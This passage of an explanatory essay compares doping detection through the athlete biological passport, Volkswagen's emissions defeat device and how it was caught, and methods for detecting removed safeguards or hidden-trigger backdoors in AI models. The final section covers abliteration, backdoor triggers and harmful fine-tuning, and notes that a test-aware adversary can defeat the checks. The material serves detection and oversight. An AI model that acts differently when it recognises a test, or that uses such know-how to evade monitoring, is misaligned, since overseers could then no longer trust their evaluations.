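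*EPO and the athlete biological passport* (2022) describes a placebo-controlled trial in which 12 men took larger doses of EPO and then, after a break, smaller ones. The software flagged 49% of their samples from the first phase, 24% from the second, and only one sample from the placebo group. The 24% may overstate how often the software flags small doses alone, because the men's blood might not have fully recovered from the first phase.

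The size of the doses explains some of the disagreement, but the researchers also measured different things. Heuberger and colleagues counted riders whose whole record looked suspicious to a person reviewing it. Ashenden and colleagues relied on software with limits of 99.9%, which a reading is less likely to cross than limits of 99%. The 2022 trial counted samples, and a doped athlete can give several normal samples and one abnormal one.

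A person who reads the whole series may notice a pattern even when few readings are outside the limits. In an older study of blood transfusions, the software detected 20% of the cyclists who had received their own blood, while an expert who did not know which cyclists these were detected 80% over a season.

Unlike testers, all these researchers also collected clean samples before the doping began and chose when to collect the rest. An athlete who dopes in secret can try to keep testers from doing either.

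### Small transfusions and RNA markers

Transfusions of an athlete's own blood are harder to detect than EPO, and small ones are the hardest. *mRNA Biomarkers in Dried Blood Spots May Improve Detection of Autologous Blood* (Andersen, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 47 trained volunteers. Half of them donated a standard amount of blood and, four weeks later, received a small part of the red cells back. Earlier work had shown that a reinfusion this small improved time-trial performance. In the same volunteers, the official passport had detected only 29% of the reinfusions, at a specificity of 99%.

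Andersen and colleagues tested whether RNA would be a better marker. Cells make RNA copies of a gene when they use it, and developing red cells make many RNA copies of the genes ALAS2 and CA1. After the donation, as the volunteers' bodies replaced the lost blood, ALAS2 RNA rose to 2.7 times its normal level, while reticulocytes rose to 1.5 times theirs. ALAS2 RNA also varied more from day to day in people who had given no blood, which offsets part of this advantage.

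After the reinfusion, neither marker changed significantly across the group. When Andersen and colleagues compared each person with their own baseline, ALAS2 had a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 92%. They may have stopped sampling too soon. They took their last sample after six days, but in earlier studies of larger transfusions the markers were lowest after nine.

Two investigators then examined each volunteer's full series of results without knowing who had received blood, and classified 45 of the 47 correctly. But the series included the weeks after the donation, when the changes were largest. A tester who took no samples in those weeks would have much less evidence for detecting a small transfusion.

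Innocent causes also affect the new markers. *Evaluating Transcriptomic Biomarkers for rHuEPO Detection* (Obratov, Sutehall and colleagues, 2026) checked 153 genes that respond to EPO against studies of exercise and altitude. Altitude affected 94 of the genes and exercise affected 34, including ALAS2 and CA1, and some genes responded to both. The 50 that responded to neither are better candidates for a test, though nobody has yet validated them for this purpose.

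A marker can still be useful if doping changes it much more than ordinary life does. According to *Comparison of Dried Blood Spot Sampling Methods for RNA‐Based Biomarker Measurement* (Bejder, Schlechten and colleagues, 2026), CA1 RNA rises by about 40–50% at moderate altitude and by 200% or more with EPO, even at low doses. So the RNA markers seem promising for detecting EPO, but much less so for detecting small transfusions.

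Their more immediate benefit may be convenience. Bejder and colleagues found that drops of dried blood gave nearly the same RNA results whether they came from a vein, a fingertip or a small device on the upper arm. Athletes can use the device themselves, and the dried samples don't need refrigerated transport, so officials could test more often. That would make it harder to dope between tests.

### What a flag is worth

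In the cycling trial, the less accurate specialist flagged 22 riders, 21 of whom had taken EPO. But half the riders in the trial were doping, and the proportion who dope in real sport probably differs greatly between events and countries.

The table applies the formula from the first section to 1,000 athletes, using the trial's sensitivity of 91.3% and its lower specificity of 95.8%. The last column repeats the calculation with a specificity of 99%.

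| Athletes doping | Dopers flagged | Clean athletes flagged | Chance that a flagged athlete has doped | Same chance at 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 42 | 18% | 48% |
| 10% | 91 | 38 | 71% | 91% |
| 30% | 274 | 29 | 90% | 98% |

A flagged athlete could therefore be probably innocent or almost certainly guilty, depending on the sport. If the other specialist's specificity really were 100%, every flagged athlete would be a doper at any base rate, but a sample of 24 clean riders is too small to establish that specificity. Even with a true false-alarm rate of 12%, a sample of that size would produce no false alarms about 5% of the time.

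The calculation also shows why a more sensitive marker is not always better. Suppose that 10% of athletes had recently received a small transfusion, and that the rates from the transfusion study held in the field. Flags from the official passport, which detected 29% of reinfusions, would be right about 76% of the time. ALAS2 detected 42%, but its flags would be right only about 36% of the time because its specificity was lower.

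Having three experts should reduce mistakes, but by less than three independent judgments would, because they all read the same profile and one of them has already judged it to be likely doping. An undiagnosed illness that looks like doping could mislead all three. A different kind of evidence would help more than adding a fourth expert.

### Using flags to find other evidence

Officials therefore also use the passport to decide whom to test, when and for what. A urine test for EPO will find nothing in most athletes on most days, but it is much more likely to find the drug in someone whose reticulocytes have just jumped. In the cycling trial, the main urine test at first wrongly flagged 4.3% of samples from riders on placebo, but a second analysis cleared all of those samples. A confirmed positive result can thus settle a case when the blood profile is inconclusive.

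A negative urine test is much weaker evidence than a positive one. A flagged athlete in the middle row of the table has a 71% chance of having doped. If a urine test that detects 63.8% of doped samples came back negative, the chance would still be about 47%, assuming that the two tests' errors were unrelated. If the athlete had last taken EPO several weeks before the urine test, the negative result would mean almost nothing.

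Finding no EPO at all in a urine sample, natural or synthetic, can suggest doping. Laboratories got this result for 17 of the trial's samples, and 14 of those came from riders who had received the drug. Heuberger and colleagues suggest following up such results with further tests but would not treat them as proof.

When an athlete's urinary steroid profile looks suspicious, a laboratory measures the carbon isotopes in the testosterone, which can show that it came from outside the body. No equivalent test exists for transfusions of an athlete's own red cells. Laboratories can look in urine for chemicals that leach out of plastic blood bags, but Andersen and colleagues describe this only as a way to choose whom to test.

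Laboratories can also keep samples for up to ten years and retest them when better tests become available. An athlete's passport helps them choose which samples to retest. Some of the best evidence comes from investigations rather than from testing athletes. In 2006, Spanish police investigating a doping network found stored bags of blood, along with EPO and steroids. DNA can link a bag to an athlete, which is more direct evidence of doping than any change in haemoglobin.

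Krumm and colleagues counted more than 180 violations established through the passport between 2009 and 2022. That figure excludes athletes who failed a direct test after the passport flagged them, and any who stopped doping because they feared being flagged.

### When athletes dispute the passport

The World Anti-Doping Code requires the prosecuting body to prove a violation to the tribunal's "comfortable satisfaction", a standard higher than a balance of probabilities but lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a passport case, the two sides usually argue about whether doping explains the profile better than the athlete's account does.

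Rhonex Kipruto, a Kenyan distance runner, attributed his abnormal results to natural characteristics of his body and to medical conditions. In May 2024 the World Athletics disciplinary tribunal rejected this defence and banned him for six years. According to CAS, the tribunal concluded that the abnormalities were "more likely to be due to blood manipulation". Kipruto denied doping and appealed.

By contrast, Norah Jeruto, the 2022 world steeplechase champion, was cleared. Sport Resolutions' *World Athletics v Norah Jeruto* describes a charge based on several abnormal samples collected between 2016 and 2022. Jeruto blamed stomach ulcers and COVID-19, the Associated Press reported. A bleeding ulcer would affect the blood markers in much the same way as drawing off a bag of blood.

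The disciplinary tribunal cleared Jeruto in October 2023. World Athletics appealed and asked for a four-year ban, but CAS (2024) dismissed the appeal. Under the official procedure, the case could have gone this far only if three experts had agreed that doping was likely. Two panels of lawyers and arbitrators heard that evidence and still did not find a violation, so expert agreement does not guarantee a conviction.

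Some scientists think the system is still too hard on athletes. *Prohibited Olympic Medalist with PIEZO1 VUS Who Claims Innocence* (Sonkodi, Kováts and colleagues, 2024) defends an unnamed medallist whose appeal to CAS was pending when it was written. The medallist's passport contained 43 valid samples, and two haemoglobin readings were outside the personal limits, one of which followed a legal blood donation. None of the readings was unusual for the general population.

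That last point is a weak defence, because the passport is meant to find changes that look normal in the general population. The number of samples is a better argument. If the readings were independent, a clean athlete who gave 43 samples would have about a 35% chance of at least one haemoglobin reading outside the 99% limits. The experts would need to rely on the pattern, including the reticulocytes, rather than on a single reading outside the limits.

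Sonkodi and colleagues also sequenced DNA from the athlete and both parents. They found rare variants in PIEZO1, a gene that affects red blood cells, and suggested that these might explain the results, but they did not show that the variants had any such effect. An inherited variant would have been present when the athlete gave the first sample, so it could more easily explain a lifelong unusual level than a sudden change. It might still make someone's blood react unusually strongly to hard exercise, which is roughly what Sonkodi and colleagues propose.

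Once the experts have agreed, an athlete may have to find the cause of an odd blood profile years after the event, and some innocent people will fail. But if any unexplained genetic variant were enough for an acquittal, almost everyone could find one. The fairest approach for tribunals is probably to ask how well doping explains the timing and direction of the changes, and not to treat a failed alternative explanation as proof of guilt.

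### Gene doping

Gene doping would make the athlete's own cells produce more of a useful protein, such as EPO. WADA banned it in 2003 and added gene editing to the prohibited list in 2018. *Gen-Doping* (Thevis, Thomas and Naumann, 2026) reports that nobody has yet proved a case in an athlete. It also notes that online sellers already advertise unapproved products containing EPO genes, so the lack of cases may partly reflect the lack of tests.

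Laboratories have made the most progress in detecting added genes. A natural human gene usually consists of coding stretches separated by non-coding ones. Gene therapies often leave out the non-coding stretches to save space, so the coding stretches meet at junctions that natural DNA does not have. A laboratory can search for these junctions, much as food inspectors search for the junction between inserted DNA and a plant's own. WADA accredited a test of this kind for added EPO genes in 2020. Similar tests found the added gene in the blood of monkeys and horses for months.

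Other treatments temporarily silence a gene with short pieces of artificial RNA, for example to promote muscle growth. Manufacturers chemically alter this RNA so that it lasts longer in the body, and these alterations make it detectable. WADA accredited a test for it in 2015.

Gene editing is much harder to detect because the editing tool soon breaks down. Laboratories can test for one part of it, a bacterial protein called Cas9. In mice, they could find the protein for only several hours after a dose, so a tester would need to arrive on almost exactly the right day.

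After that, a small edit may look inherited, as it can in a child, because some people are born with mutations that improve endurance. Editing a living adult would probably change only some cells, leaving a mixture of edited and unedited ones. Lehto and colleagues point out that such a mixture would not prove editing either, since natural mutations in the womb can also leave a person with genetically different cells.

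The blood sample might not contain the edited cells. An athlete who edited muscle tissue could have ordinary DNA in the blood, and anti-doping officials do not take muscle biopsies. Thevis and colleagues also think ethical and privacy objections make routine whole-genome sequencing of athletes unlikely.

The passport could still help because it records effects. If an edit suddenly increased an athlete's red cell production, haemoglobin should rise, whatever the DNA looked like. The experts might conclude that some kind of blood doping was likely, even if they didn't know which kind. But if an athlete was edited before the first sample, the baseline would already include the effect, and the athlete would look like someone born with an unusual talent.

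### What the passport depends on

The passport works, as far as it does, because sports bodies know whom they are regulating. They keep lists of elite athletes, require them to report where they will be, and can test them without notice. Athletes accept this because they cannot compete otherwise. A runner who dopes but never enters a sanctioned race has no passport, and WADA has no practical way to create one.

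Testing also has to be compulsory and repeated. If athletes could choose when to give blood, dopers would wait until their levels were back to normal. Because officials need a baseline before they suspect anyone, they must spend years testing many people who have done nothing wrong.

Finally, the passport works well only if an athlete's blood is fairly stable. In the illustrative model, five samples lowered the upper limit from 179 to 159 g/L because one person's readings varied much less than readings across the population. If the standard deviation within each person were 15 instead of 5, the limit would fall only from about 196 to 188, and an athlete who normally measured 145 could add 40 g/L without being flagged. The weights of a released AI model do not vary at all, but nobody has to submit an altered copy for comparison.

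## Testing when the product cannot tell it is being tested: defeat devices

Anti-doping officials need years of samples because every athlete's blood is different. All cars of one model leave the factory with the same engine and software, so regulators can test one car to learn about the rest, but only if it runs the same way on the road as in the test. From model year 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States whose software ran the engine cleanly only while the drive resembled an official test.

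### How the software recognised a test

In an emissions laboratory, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The main US city test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Regulators publish this pattern of speeds so that any laboratory can repeat the test, but a manufacturer can also use the pattern to program an engine to recognise the test.

Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), worked out how Volkswagen's defeat device worked. The engine control unit is a computer that reads the car's sensors and controls fuel injection and exhaust flow. Bosch built the unit and wrote its code, and Volkswagen chose the settings. One setting, which Bosch's documents called the "acoustic condition", switched the engine between a test mode and a normal driving mode.

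The car normally started in test mode. The software stored a lower and an upper limit for the distance that a car would have covered at each moment of a known test. If $d(s)$ is the distance covered after $s$ seconds, the car could stay in test mode at time $t$ only if at least one stored profile $i$ satisfied

$$L_i(s) \le d(s) \le U_i(s) \quad \text{for every } s \le t.$$

The city test averages 34 km/h, so a car following it covers about 3.4 km in six minutes. A driver who joins a motorway immediately might cover 12 km in that time. Once the distance driven over time fell outside every test profile, the software switched to normal driving mode and weakened the emission controls.

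The check could be crude because the car risked failing a test only if the software mistook the test for an ordinary drive. If it mistook an ordinary drive for a test, the car merely ran clean for longer than necessary. General Motors had relied on an even cruder sign in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the engine used a dirtier fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

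Volkswagen's defeat device became more elaborate. Contag and colleagues found no distance profiles in documents from 2005, five in 2007 and seven in 2009. Some later software had ten, one of which was loose enough to match ten different official tests. That profile would also match many ordinary drives, but the software could exclude those by checking the steering wheel. If the wheel stayed more than 20 degrees off centre for over a second, the software ruled the profile out, since nobody needs to steer a car on rollers.

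Weakening the controls had practical benefits. Sending exhaust back through the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which clogs the car's soot filter. Contag and colleagues cite a complaint in which New York's attorney general alleged that the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, although Volkswagen had to make it last 120,000.

The Fiat 500X had a simpler device. Part of its exhaust system traps nitrogen oxides and has to purge them regularly, which uses extra fuel. The software allowed more frequent purging for the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, long enough to cover a typical test. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesels could detect a laboratory test. That may have been true in a narrow sense, because the timer measured only how long it had been since the engine started.

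### The road tests and the admission

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's fraud while studying a different question. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to find out for European governments whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving. In 2013, a team at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars for the ICCT and drove them on public roads in the United States.

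Two of the three cars were Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat. Both passed in the laboratory, but ICCT's *Ten Years After Dieselgate* reports that on the road they emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within its limit, so the Volkswagens' high readings were probably not caused by faulty instruments or by a limit that no diesel could meet.

The ICCT published the results in 2014 and reported them to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's air regulator. It also alerted Volkswagen to a possible problem. Nobody outside the company could yet explain the gap. A faulty part or a badly chosen setting might have caused it, and Volkswagen offered similar technical explanations. In December 2014 the company began a recall to update the software.

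California's regulator then tested the updated cars in the laboratory and on the road, and still found excess emissions. It varied the tests to look for a cause, but none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results. The regulators refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company could explain the excess emissions. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed a defeat device.

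The EPA says about 590,000 vehicles in the United States had defeat-device software. Volkswagen admitted to 11 million worldwide, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*.

### Excess emissions did not prove a banned device

The road tests proved that the cars emitted far more than they did in the laboratory, but not why. Proof of a defeat device came from the company's admission and, later, from its code and Bosch's technical documents.

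Volkswagen also admitted to installing defeat devices in cars that the EPA had not identified. On 2 November 2015, the EPA accused the company of installing one in certain 3.0-litre diesels from model years 2014 to 2016. Later that month, company officials told the agency that all their US 3.0-litre diesels had contained one since 2009.

Other carmakers' results show that a high reading proves little by itself. After the scandal, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times that limit, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Most of these manufacturers did not hide the software that reduced their emission controls, but argued that the law allowed it.

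European law gave them some support, because the limits applied only to the laboratory test. In the British lawsuits over these cars, both sides agreed that the cars did not have to meet those limits on the road, according to the High Court's official summary of the judgment, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026). A driver could therefore measure road emissions at ten times the limit without proving a violation. The law prohibited the device, so somebody had to show what the software did.

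### Searching engine software for defeat devices

Contag and colleagues wrote a program, CurveDiff, to search for Volkswagen's defeat device in firmware, the software stored in a car's control unit. They got firmware from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from car enthusiasts who alter their engines for better performance. The Bosch documents that explained parts of the code also came from enthusiasts' websites.

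CurveDiff did not need to run the firmware. It searched for a distinctive calculation:

1. It found places where the code looked up values on two different curves at the same point in time.
2. It checked whether the code then compared both values with a third number, such as the distance driven.
3. It extracted the curves and compared them with the published speed patterns of official tests.

The third step makes the evidence hard to explain away. A manufacturer might have an innocent reason to monitor time and distance, but would struggle to give one for storing the outline of a government test.

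The program successfully analysed 924 of 963 firmware files and found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 924, or 44%. In 333 of those 406, at least one test profile was active. In 247 files, Contag and colleagues confirmed that the switch affected the settings for exhaust recirculation, which showed that the code could do more than recognise a test. The average analysis took under two minutes, far less than a laboratory test.

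The 44% is a share of the files the researchers collected, and is weak evidence of the share of cars on the road. Some of the files dated from 2016, after Volkswagen's admission, but they don't necessarily show that the company was still cheating, because a repaired car could keep the old check and use the same clean settings in both modes.

A larger weakness is that the researchers had to know what they were looking for. CurveDiff could not find Fiat's timer because the timer has no distance curves, and Contag and colleagues found it by reading the documents and code themselves. A manufacturer could also hide the check by splitting it between several parts of the program. Food laboratories also need to know which edit to look for, so they have difficulty detecting undisclosed edits in crops.

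### When may software protect the engine?

The US definition covers any emission control feature that makes the controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use. A feature is exempt if the official test substantially includes those conditions, if the vehicle needs it to protect against damage or accidents, if it does no more than starting the engine requires, or if it applies only to emergency vehicles.

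The EU definition similarly covers design features that respond to temperature, speed or some other measurement and make the emission controls less effective in normal use. The EU also allows exceptions for starting the engine, and for protecting it from damage and keeping the vehicle safe.

European manufacturers relied heavily on the engine protection exception. Recirculated exhaust can leave deposits in a cold engine, so many manufacturers programmed their cars to recirculate less in cold weather. In one case that reached the EU's Court of Justice, the recirculation system worked fully only between 15 and 33°C. The car passed the laboratory test, which took place between 20 and 30°C, but many European roads are colder than 15°C for much of the year.

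The court gave its main answers in two stages, beginning with the CLCV case in December 2020. It held there that software which improves emission controls during an approval test is a defeat device, even if the controls sometimes work equally well in normal driving. It also limited the engine protection exception to sudden risks of damage that would endanger people while the car was moving, so manufacturers could not use it to prevent gradual wear or clogging.

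In July 2022, the court applied this to the temperature limits in GSMB Invest and two related cases. It held that normal use means real driving conditions in the EU, so software that reduced emissions controls below 15°C was a defeat device. The manufacturer could rely on engine protection only if no other technical solution was available when regulators approved the car. Even then, the software was illegal if it would normally operate for most of the year, because the exception would otherwise apply more often than the rule.

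### A narrower definition in Britain

In an earlier British case, a High Court judge called Volkswagen's software "a fundamental subversion of the test", according to Auto Express' *VW emissions scandal*. A much larger set of lawsuits, with about 1.6 million claimants, also involves other manufacturers. The trial tested the claims on 20 sample vehicles from Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault and Peugeot-Citroën.

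In July 2026, Lady Justice Cockerill ruled largely for the manufacturers. She held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the official test and be intended to make the emission controls work better during it. Showing that software weakened the controls on the road was not enough. According to One Essex Court's *Landmark judgment in diesel emissions litigation* (2026), an account from the chambers of some of Nissan's barristers, she considered this "the only workable solution".

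She followed the EU court's 2020 decision, which was binding in Britain, but not GSMB Invest, which came after Brexit and was not binding. She thought GSMB Invest rested on a factual mistake in the question referred to the EU court and on flawed legal reasoning.

On this definition, only three of the 20 cars contained a banned device, one Mercedes and two Peugeot-Citroëns. Cockerill also considered what she would have found on the claimants' broader definition. Constable (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, reports that, by the claimants' count, 12 of the 20 would then have contained one. The choice of definition therefore changed the result for nine cars on the same evidence.

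Constable, the judge managing the next stage of the case, also describes how the two banned devices worked. The Mercedes device controlled the engine's coolant temperature and ran on a timer that lasted slightly longer than the official test. Mercedes' engineering expert could not give a credible explanation for it. The Peugeot-Citroën device split the main fuel injection in two when seven conditions were met at once, as they were in the motorway part of the test, but on the road it operated for one second.

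Cockerill found that the main purpose of the split injection was to reduce noise and soot, but she still classed it as a defeat device because its design gave the best results during the test. A court can therefore infer an improper purpose from how software operates, without a confession or an incriminating email.

But a definition based on purpose can give odd results. Claims Journal's *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions* (2026) reports that the Mercedes device was illegal even though Cockerill found that it did not make the emission controls less effective. Other devices that did weaken the controls in normal driving were lawful because they were not designed around the test.

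A car that reduces its emissions controls at 5°C probably has a defeat device under the EU court's approach, but probably not in Britain unless the manufacturer chose that temperature to do well in the test. Even the broader British alternative would cover only temperatures between 3 and 30°C, the range Cockerill considered normal, so the same reduction at 0°C would be lawful.

The manufacturers' best argument is that every engine balances nitrogen oxides against soot, fuel use and wear. If any reduction in emission control on the road counted as a defeat device, ordinary engineering decisions could become illegal. But the narrow definition allows a manufacturer to gain much of the benefit of cheating by running full emission controls only in a temperature range that includes the laboratory's. The EU court's approach seems better suited to reducing pollution, provided engineers also know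 in advance which conditions the law counts as normal.

Claimants would have had trouble proving their case even under the broader definition. Cockerill held that they must show a real reduction in the effectiveness of the controls, and that studying the software without testing the car would usually not be enough. None of the experts' methods for isolating the effect of a single setting fully satisfied her. If the claimants proved that a device existed, the manufacturer would have to prove that an exception applied.

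The litigation continues. Cockerill held that owners can sue for damages if their car has a banned device, and in August 2026 Constable allowed a trial about compensation against Mercedes alone. Mercedes has told the court that it owes these customers nothing because they suffered no loss, according to Law360's *Mercedes Says It Owes Dieselgate Customers Nothing*. In October, the High Court refused the claimants permission to appeal against the July ruling, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). They can still ask the Court of Appeal for permission, and Leigh Day's *Lawyers to appeal Dieselgate trial judgment* (2026) confirms that their lawyers intend to.

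### Making tests harder to recognise

The European Commission responded to the scandal by adding an on-road test to the approval process. A tester attaches portable instruments to the car and drives it in real traffic, so the speeds differ on every trip. By 2019, every new passenger car sold in Europe had to pass this test, according to the ICCT.

Volkswagen's method would work badly against a test that can look like almost any ordinary drive. Its software could leave test mode only when a drive no longer resembled any known test, so it would have to keep the emission controls on almost all the time, and the manufacturer would gain little by cheating.

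The on-road test still has limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, so a manufacturer could weaken the emissions controls outside them. Since 2016, EU law has therefore required manufacturers to declare any software that does so. This also simplifies enforcement, because inspectors who find undeclared software can prove a violation without first settling whether the engine needed protection.

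A manufacturer that intends to cheat can leave the software out of its declaration. Before 2015, US law required carmakers to disclose such features, but Volkswagen had not disclosed its defeat device. Regulators need their own tests to check what manufacturers tell them.

One week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices. Regulators can do this by changing one condition of the official test at a time. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* (2019) sets out a seven-step method that needs no access to the code. In trials on two Mercedes C-Class cars, nitrogen oxide emissions were up to 20 times the limit under some conditions outside the official test. Investigators can use such a result to work out which part of the software to ask about.

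EU countries must also carry out a minimum number of independent checks each year on vehicles that regulators have already approved. Repeated checks are useful even if each one is unreliable. Suppose a model's software detects 80% of surprise tests. A single test would have a 20% chance of exposing it, but ten independent tests would have a chance of $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The tests have to differ, because software that detects one would detect ten identical copies. Unlike a positive doping test, which implicates only one athlete, one bad result puts the whole model under suspicion because all the cars run the same software.

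Roadside instruments can check far more cars. They measure the exhaust of passing traffic, so neither the driver nor the software has any warning. ICCT's *10 years after Dieselgate* (2025) describes early projects in London and Paris that each measured several hundred thousand vehicles. A single high reading could come from a cold engine, a broken part or a car whose owner has removed its emission controls, but high readings from hundreds of cars of the same model are much more likely to result from a decision by the manufacturer.

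### Newer cars and older ones

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported in *Manipulating vehicle emissions* (2023) that nobody had found evidence of a defeat device since 2020. But campaigners at Transport & Environment say in *Dieselgate 10-year anniversary*, a joint statement to the EU, that up to 19.1 million vehicles on European roads probably still have them.

The two claims mostly concern different cars. The Joint Research Centre was monitoring how well manufacturers followed the rules adopted after the scandal. The campaigners were counting older cars still in use, and their figure comes from a 2023 ICCT estimate. In 2025, the ICCT estimated that 16 million vehicles in Europe and the UK still had suspicious emissions, including 11 million with extreme ones. Most diesels built before 2018 remained high emitters despite recalls.

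The reliability of the Joint Research Centre's statement depends on how thorough its search was, and the centre belongs to the body that proposed the reforms. But independent measurements suggest that the reforms worked. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) uses roadside readings taken across Europe between 2013 and 2023. Average nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesels fell almost to the level of petrol cars after on-road testing began. Before that, they had long been rising even as the legal limits became stricter.

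However, an average can hide a few bad models. The ICCT reports that even diesels certified to the strictest standards sometimes emit two to four times the limit. Undiscovered defeat devices could explain this, but so could wear, faults or tampering by owners.

The figures for older cars have a different weakness. The ICCT infers banned devices from exhaust measurements, calling extreme emissions "almost certain" evidence of one. Cockerill examined the software of 20 older cars and found that most of it was lawful under her definition. The 16 million figure is therefore a better estimate of how many cars pollute too much than of how many a court would find illegal. The pollution is harmful even if the software is lawful, and a study that the ICCT cites attributes 124,000 premature deaths between 2009 and 2024 to these emissions.

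### Why outsiders could catch Volkswagen

The ICCT had no power to inspect Volkswagen's offices or demand its software. It needed only cars, portable instruments and a road, because exhaust is a physical output that anyone with the right equipment can measure. People who test AI models for similar behaviour can see only the answers to questions they think to ask.

Regulators also knew who was responsible, and Volkswagen needed their approval every year to keep selling new cars. When they withheld it, the company had to explain its results or lose sales. A manufacturer that could sell anonymously or without approval could have ignored the regulators.

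Access to the code matters most when a manufacturer disputes the accusation. Contag and colleagues had to rely partly on documents leaked to car enthusiasts, which is a poor basis for routine enforcement. In the British litigation, the manufacturers had to disclose documents to the claimants. Duane Morris' *English Court Gives Green Light for Public to Access Unredacted Pleadings* reports that the High Court also gave the public access to the settings that controlled the manufacturers' emission systems.

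Neither the code nor a road test is likely to be enough by itself in a difficult case. A regulator with the power to demand both can read the software to find the conditions in which it weakens the emissions controls, then drive the car in those conditions and measure the exhaust.

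## Checking whether a model's safeguards have been removed

The less access an inspector has to an AI model, the fewer tests they can run, and the easier the remaining tests are to fool. A platform such as Hugging Face has the suspect file and can usually download the original as well. Someone investigating an online chatbot may only be able to send it messages, and nobody can inspect a copy on a stranger's laptop.

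### With the original and the suspect file

The easiest check uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different code. If the suspect file's hash matches the one the developer published, the file is the original. A mismatch is only weak evidence that someone removed the safeguards, because people often compress models to run them on ordinary computers, which changes most of the stored numbers. Messenger (2026) notes in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* that hashes fail on such lawful variations.

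The inspector can also subtract the original weights from the suspect ones to see which changed and by how much. Nobody can tell how the changes affect the model's behaviour by reading a list of several billion small differences, so researchers look for patterns in them.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, describe one way to check a model for removed safeguards. A model stores its weights in large tables, and a technique called singular value decomposition splits the change fine-tuning made to each table into patterns, ranked by size. Zhong and Raghunathan expected the largest patterns to correspond to whatever fine-tuning had taught the model. To check, they recorded the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing a text. They measured how closely the activations lined up with each large pattern during ordinary conversations, then flagged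 any text whose activations fell outside the usual range.

Most of the test models refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a hidden trigger, which was a particular word or phrase. In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged 93–100% of the replies to prompts containing the trigger, and fewer than 1% of ordinary texts. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of the replies to such prompts, probably because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in ordinary conversations.

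The method was less consistent on models trained to forget a subject. It flagged 95% of the relevant replies from one model but only 36% from another, which was supposed to have forgotten hazardous biology and hacking. Capability unlocking would add that kind of knowledge instead of suppressing it, so the 36% result is a reason to be cautious about using weight differences to detect unlocking.

These figures come from monitoring models in use, when somebody types the trigger. An inspector who audits a model beforehand has only sample conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million of them through three popular models and examined the ones that matched each pattern most strongly. This revealed, for example, that Alibaba's Qwen model had learned to use emojis often, which a separate test confirmed. But the audit cannot find a secret trigger that isn't in any of the samples.

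### A test for removed refusals

Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combined two measurements to answer the question a platform would actually ask. The first uses activations. A model with working refusals processes harmful and harmless requests differently, and Hurtado compared the size of this gap in the two models:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{gap in the suspect model}}{\text{gap in the original}}.$$

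The ratio is near 1 if the refusals are intact and falls towards 0 as someone removes them. The second measurement is the share of the weight change that belongs to the single largest pattern. If the patterns in a table have sizes $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \ldots$, with $\sigma_1$ the largest, the share is

$$E = \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}.$$

Three patterns with sizes 9, 2 and 1 would give a share of 94%, while three equal patterns would give 33%. Abliteration, which edits weights directly to remove refusals, tends to produce a high share. Some harmless edits do too, and training that strengthens refusals can as well, so Hurtado did not rely on this measurement alone.

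Hurtado tried the combined test on 57 public models with their refusals removed and 37 with harmless modifications. It caught 53 of the 57 and wrongly flagged about 14% of the others. When Hurtado set the threshold using some model families and tested it on another family, it caught 90% of the models with refusals removed and wrongly flagged 11% of the others.

The false-alarm rate was measured on only 37 harmless models, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 22%. None of the 37 had been trained to strengthen its refusals, so Hurtado considers the measured rate optimistic. A developer who made a model safer might therefore be suspected of removing its safeguards.

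The comparison still works if the checker uses the wrong original model by mistake. Hurtado compared an abliterated chat model with an earlier release from the same family that predated its chat training, and still found the edit. However, someone who knows how the test works can defeat it, so Hurtado recommends treating it as a filter and getting the original from its developer, not from the uploader.

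Training records would help, but perhaps less than expected. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes AI agents that read the training data and question the model before and after fine-tuning. They are meant for companies that fine-tune models for customers and so see all the training data. The agents caught some attempts to hide harmful examples in a cipher, but overall they detected only about half of the harmful fine-tuning jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A regulator who demanded records from a publisher would also have to check that they were genuine.

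### With the suspect file alone

An uploader may not say which model a file came from, or may say so falsely. Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, built a scanner that can give a first answer without the original. It relies on the same gap between harmful and harmless requests, but compares the gap with a fixed standard:

1. The scanner gives the model 16 pairs of similarly worded prompts, such as a request for help building a bomb and one for help building a birdhouse.
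2. It records the model's activations at the end of each prompt. Models process text in a stack of layers, and the scanner uses one near the middle.
3. It finds the direction that leads from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one, and measures each prompt's position along it.
4. It divides the distance between the two averages by the typical spread within each group.

The score is therefore

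$$\text{separation} = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma},$$

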